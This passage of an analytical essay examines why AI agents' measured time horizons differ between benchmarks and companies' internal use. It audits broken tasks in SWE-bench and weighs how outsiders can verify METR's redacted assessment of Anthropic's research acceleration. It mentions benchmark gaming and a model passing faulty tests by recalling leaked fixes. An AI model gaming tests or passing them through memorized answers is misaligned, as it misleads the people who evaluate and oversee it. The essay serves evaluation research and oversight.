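The formula predicts a horizon of 108 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (*C* = 2.51), close to the 110 that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reports. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it predicts 37 minutes, while METR measured 59. The formula explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. It is also very sensitive to capability, since adding 0.1 to *C* lengthens the predicted horizon by 45%.

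These are horizons at 50% success. Naam makes the same kind of conversion at 80% success, where horizons are several times shorter. His numbers may not match the 2025 formula, because Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale and METR has revised its horizons.

Naam also estimates that the best models' 80% horizon on September 1 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If his ratios of 33 and 41 are based on the same internal figures, the benchmark-based horizons for the companies' own models were a little over six hours.

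A horizon of 12 minutes sounds odd beside OpenAI's report that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. But the two figures are compatible. One can draw METR's kind of curve through the success rates for the two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour bands that The Rundown AI lists, using the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale:

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's success rates | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
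|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

This calculation is crude, because two points determine each curve and the 80% horizons are for tasks much shorter than those in either band. Still, it comes close to Naam's 12 minutes and shows how much the result depends on choosing 80%. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown far more slowly than forecasts predicted. By this calculation, he is right at 80%, but at 50% the horizon doubled about every five months, not so far from METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months. Agents improved more on the long tasks than on the somewhat shorter ones, which flattened the curve and held the 80% horizon down.

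### The objections Naam lists

The first of Naam's three objections to his own comparison is that the index may be the wrong measure. It includes skills that have little to do with AI research, and companies' models differ in their strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse. They also fitted their formula to models with horizons of at most a few hours, so an estimate of 26.7 hours extrapolates far beyond their data.

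But the gap doesn't depend on the index. METR's November tests put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about a work week. If that means 40 hours, it is 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table. OpenAI's researchers didn't all use Astra, and the comparison combines two rough estimates, but changing the measure evidently won't remove most of the disagreement.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be further ahead than OpenAI and Google. Commenting on METR's November assessment of Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast on the index in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025 but have since taken the lead. This could help explain why Naam's ratio for OpenAI rises from 33 to 133 when he uses the best models available instead of matching models. It can't explain the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's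 models with OpenAI's own use of them. If Anthropic published success rates for its researchers' tasks, sorted by length, readers could see whether its internal horizon was also longer.

The last objection is that some of the tasks people delegate may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix an experiment that failed because of a broken machine, or to find a file that somebody deleted. METR's tasks are mostly free of this problem, because METR usually sets a task's length by timing people who completed it.

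A few impossible tasks can shorten an 80% horizon drastically. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve with *β* = 0.5, as in the earlier example of METR's formula, this makes the 80% horizon about 7 times shorter but the 50% horizon only 1.6 times shorter. If more than 20% are impossible, no task is short enough for the agent to reach 80%. OpenAI could check for this in its shortest tasks. If agents still failed 15% of the jobs that take a person two minutes, and experts given the same requests failed them too, impossible tasks would be a large part of the explanation.

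### Other causes and how to tell them apart

METR warned long before Naam's article that its tasks are "much cleaner" than most paid work. They are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a factor of 33 between two kinds of work would not be surprising. To find out how much cleanliness matters, a company could rewrite a sample of real requests, giving each one full instructions and an automatic test, and run the same agents on both versions. A much higher success rate on the rewritten requests would mean the untidiness of real work was the obstacle.

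Cotra gives some reason to expect that result. She points to agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or moved a very large game to a different system. These jobs were precisely specified and would take people weeks or months. The agents did them imperfectly, but better than their measured horizons would have suggested.

Missing context affects both how well the agent does and how long people take. An agent that doesn't know why a team abandoned a method last spring may try it again. In Hua and Lian's pharmaceutical study, the share of criteria that agents met was about nine percentage points lower when they had to find the relevant files themselves. The company could measure the effect of missing context by giving agents an insider's notes and seeing whether they succeeded more often.

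Context matters even more for how long people take. METR times people who are new to a project, and it thinks its task lengths are probably too long for insiders. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with maintainers on a handful of issues in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. OpenAI has a classifier estimate how long a human would take. If those estimates assume an experienced colleague, a job that METR would call ten hours could count as one hour at OpenAI, and the two horizons would differ tenfold even if the agents did equally well. Timing both newcomers and insiders on the same requests would measure the difference directly, without running any AI.

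The same exercise would reveal ordinary errors in the estimates. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3. Both of Naam's internal horizons fall inside the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data. If OpenAI's tasks have a similar flat stretch, a slightly better agent could have a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 12, which would lower the ratio from 33 to 13.

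Researchers also choose what to delegate, and agents are much better at some kinds of work than others. If people mostly delegate tasks on which an agent has about an even chance of succeeding, the 80% horizon will be very short however good the agent is. OpenAI reports that its researchers have been delegating longer and higher-level tasks. A company could measure the effect of these choices by spending a month giving agents tasks drawn at random from its researchers' lists, including work they would normally do themselves.

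Finally, the designs define success differently. METR's tests and OpenAI's November figures both require the agent to work alone, but METR's instructions are complete from the start, while a researcher may leave out a detail and supply it when the agent goes wrong. If most successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved human intervention in October, as in OpenAI's September report, then the 35% of tasks that agents completed alone were fewer than half of all successes, and agents completed more than 70% of tasks with or without help. That would put the 80% horizon for assisted work at several hours rather than 12 minutes.

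OpenAI could settle this point by publishing both rates for the same sessions. It would also help to know what the interventions were, because adding a missing file name is different from telling the agent how to solve the problem.

The maintainer study shows that the required quality also matters. If reviewers reject half of the work that passes automatic tests, however short the task, an agent can't reach 80% success at any task length. To isolate this cause, experts could review the agents' output on METR's tasks by the standard they apply at work, and a program could test the output from real requests.

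### How much is left for targeting

The other causes could account for the whole gap. If METR's clock ran 5 times slower than OpenAI's, the low end of what Kwa and colleagues found, and 15% of requests were impossible, the two effects would multiply to a factor of about 35. Nobody has shown that either number applies inside OpenAI. But because they might, researchers can't subtract the other causes and attribute the rest to targeting.

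Targeting alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 33. Under the 2025 formula, training for benchmarks would have had to raise the models' capability scores by 0.95 units without making them better at real work. That is more than the 0.88-unit difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The browser and compiler projects also suggest that agents can do some very long jobs when the instructions are clear.

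A smaller effect is quite plausible. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that developers can optimize models for particular benchmarks without improving them overall, and the index would not detect this if developers did it for most benchmarks at once. Developers could also have influenced results on METR's original task set, as *How to game the METR plot* argued.

If targeting doubled the benchmark-based horizons, it would account for a fifth of the gap, measured in doublings, and other causes would have to account for the remaining factor of more than 16. The doubling is only an illustration, because no one has measured the real effect. An evaluator could measure it by comparing an announced test with an unannounced one, as in the earlier example of legal tasks, if the tasks were equally clean and people of similar experience were timed on both. If agents had a six-hour horizon on the announced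 test and a three-hour horizon on the unannounced one, targeting would be the most likely reason for the difference. On present evidence, targeting may have contributed nothing to Naam's ratio, or a factor of two or three, but it is unlikely to have contributed most of it.

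## Can outsiders check the result?

Only OpenAI and Google hold the records needed to explain why their agents look so much weaker in real use than on benchmarks. Everyone else has to trust the published figures or find a way to check them.

People can check a measurement by running the same test on the same model again to see whether the score changes. They can also repeat the study with a new sample, such as other tasks or participants, to see whether the finding still holds. Or they can audit the items and the grading by reading the tasks and the model's work and deciding whether the scorer was right. Rerunning a test doesn't expose a wrong answer key, because each run is graded with the same key.

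The four designs differ in how much of this outsiders can do:

| Design | Run the same test again | Repeat with a new sample | Audit items and grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret task set | Only the evaluator can | Outsiders can write similar tasks if they know the kind of work | Only people the evaluator lets in |
| Expert grading | Anyone can if the tasks are public, but other graders may judge differently | Yes, at the same high cost | Yes, if the evaluator publishes the work and the grades |
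| Uplift trial | No, but outsiders can reanalyze the data | Yes, while people will still work without AI | Yes, if the researchers release their data |
| Deployment telemetry | Only the company can | Another company can study its own staff | Only people the company lets in |

Keeping a test from becoming a training target often makes it harder for outsiders to check, because an auditor has to see the questions, and anyone who can see the questions can train a model on them. Uplift trials mostly avoid this problem, since data on how long programmers took to fix their bugs is of little use for training. With telemetry, the main obstacles are users' privacy and the company's commercial secrets. Google DeepMind's secure enclave lets a test run without either side seeing the other's material, but it doesn't let anyone else judge the quality of the prompts.

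### Broken tasks in two public benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified was meant to be a carefully checked version of an older benchmark. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. Each problem has hidden tests that check the model's fix. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the tasks.

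In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes its audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they flagged. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description never mentioned. In one problem, for example, the task was to improve the handling of Python's type hints, but the hidden tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, so a model that fixed the problem and gave its function another name would fail.

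OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, which it had chosen because o3 struggled with them. The Decoder applied that rate to the whole benchmark, but the audit found only 82 faulty problems, about 16% of the 500. The 362 unaudited problems may contain more.

Faults like these also make leaked answers more useful to a model. When a test requires a name that the problem description doesn't mention, a model that solves the problem as described fails, while one that remembers the original fix passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and roughly which software release had introduced it. A model that failed all 82 faulty problems could score at most 83.6% on the full set of 500. If CAISI used the full set, Claude Mythos Preview's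 90% score means it passed about 30 or more of the faulty problems, by guessing or remembering the missing requirements.

The audit seems to conflict with METR's study of project maintainers, who found that the tests rarely failed a valid patch. But the engineers and the maintainers answered different questions. A test can be unfair to correct solutions in general even if a particular patch that failed it was bad. METR also covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Since the problems and tests are public, somebody could settle this by having maintainers review OpenAI's 82 problems.

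OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. In eight months, the leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them by running the code and studying models' failed attempts, and a researcher then made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, but the true share could be higher because nobody reviewed the tasks that the filter passed.

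The Decoder reports that in one broken task, the instructions specified a single space, but the hidden test required two. Other tests were too lenient, so incomplete work could pass. A model scoring 80.3% passed 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers' count.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation on July 8, the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes. OpenAI sells coding agents, and The Decoder had pointed out in February that a company may have a strategic reason to call a benchmark contaminated if the benchmark makes its rivals look good. The suspicion is fair, but readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's honesty here, because they can open the test file and check whether a test expects two spaces.

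### Who would have found this in a secret set?

Probably only the evaluator can check the result, and even the evaluator may not be able to for a long time. SWE-bench Verified had been through about 5,000 expert reviews when OpenAI released it. Jarmak (2026) warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a benchmark's reputation and the number of people who labeled it don't establish that its scorer rejects wrong answers. They also don't establish that the scorer accepts right ones.

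SWE-bench Pro has a hidden set of tasks that use code from private repositories. OpenAI's estimate of how many tasks are broken covers only the public ones. If the makers built the private tasks the same way, many of those are probably broken too, but outsiders can't count them.

A careful evaluator can do much of the checking alone. Epoch AI dealt with FrontierMath's many errors itself, though by then people had been quoting the scores for more than a year. OpenAI started from tasks that a strong model kept failing, which any evaluator can do with its own logs. Its AI agents then found most of what the engineers found, presumably at a much lower cost. An evaluator that doesn't want to send its tasks to an AI company could use an open-weight model as the investigator.

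OpenAI concluded from the first audit that the field needs more privately written benchmarks, such as GDPval. This would reduce leaks, but it would also prevent the kind of review in which an outside company finds hundreds of broken tasks in somebody else's benchmark and publishes examples that anyone can verify.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

An evaluator studying a company's internal research needs the company's permission to see the evidence and often to publish it. METR's 2026 work with Anthropic shows how much that permission can matter.

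Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate did double, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

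Part of the evidence is public. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, but outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

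Most of the remaining evidence is hidden. According to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

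The table shows where the gaps are, but it doesn't let readers do any of the three kinds of checking. They can't rerun Anthropic's benchmarks on models it never released, and METR didn't do so either. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models and worked from records and interviews. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

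Brinsa's main complaint is that, although METR controlled the conclusions, Anthropic controlled the evidence. As an example of what readers can miss, he cites Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up of its research at "not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Someone who read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect that the estimate was so close to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

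Others objected less to the redactions themselves than to who was denied the full report. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. He thinks the US Congress should see the full version. In Britain, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked for it in November. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on December 4, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

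Anthropic's reason for the redactions is that a description of how one laboratory doubled its pace could help others do the same, which people worried about fast progress want to prevent. That is a reason to keep the details from competitors, and therefore from the public, but a much weaker reason to refuse a committee that has offered to keep them confidential.

### Ways to check without publishing everything

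An evaluator can publish its tasks after it stops using them. By 1981, the makers of the PSAT, an American school exam, had begun to show students the questions and answers after the test. That year, 17-year-old Daniel Lowen challenged a question that asked how many faces remain when two particular pyramids are glued together. The official answer was seven, but Lowen showed that the correct answer was five because some of the faces merge, and about 240,000 students had their scores raised. Sun and colleagues plan to move tasks from the private part of Agents' Last Exam, an AI benchmark, into the public part over time. But developers and investors may act on a faulty score long before anyone can see the fault. Publication also gives developers examples of the kind of work the next set will contain.

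Confidential audits have a longer record in AI. In a 2025 pilot, METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and asked for further private evidence. In early 2026 it studied the agents that four companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. These audits can produce criticism. In a May review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

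Companies still have a lot of control over these audits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. For the September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. Companies have been most restrictive about the speed of their research, which is also what their competitors would most like to know. METR acknowledges that an evaluator that complains too much about redactions may not be invited back.

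An evaluator can register a plan in advance without revealing any tasks. The plan states which models it will test, how it will score them and which analysis is the main one. CAISI did something similar when it committed to its test suite before evaluating DeepSeek. A registered plan would have shown that METR did not choose 1.9 from the range of 1.1 to 2.9 after seeing the results, but it would not have narrowed the range. An evaluator can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its secret tasks, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. When it later releases the tasks, outsiders can confirm that they are the ones it used, though neither method would have caught the test that expected two spaces.

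Releasing data has produced the clearest results so far. Outsiders were able to reanalyze METR's developer trials and time horizons because METR had shared its data, and they didn't need METR's permission or its agreement with their findings. But outsiders can reanalyze only what the researchers recorded, which leaves out the tasks that participants held back from METR's second trial.

Companies can also admit several evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. A company could still choose evaluators who are easy to please.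 Cotra (2026) therefore argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can, so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators too.

This arrangement is too new to have shown whether separate evaluators reach the same answer, and dividing the work among specialists won't show it. To find out, two teams would have to study the same question independently, using the same records. If one concluded that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 and the other by a factor of 3, even readers who never saw the records would learn that the evidence doesn't settle the question.
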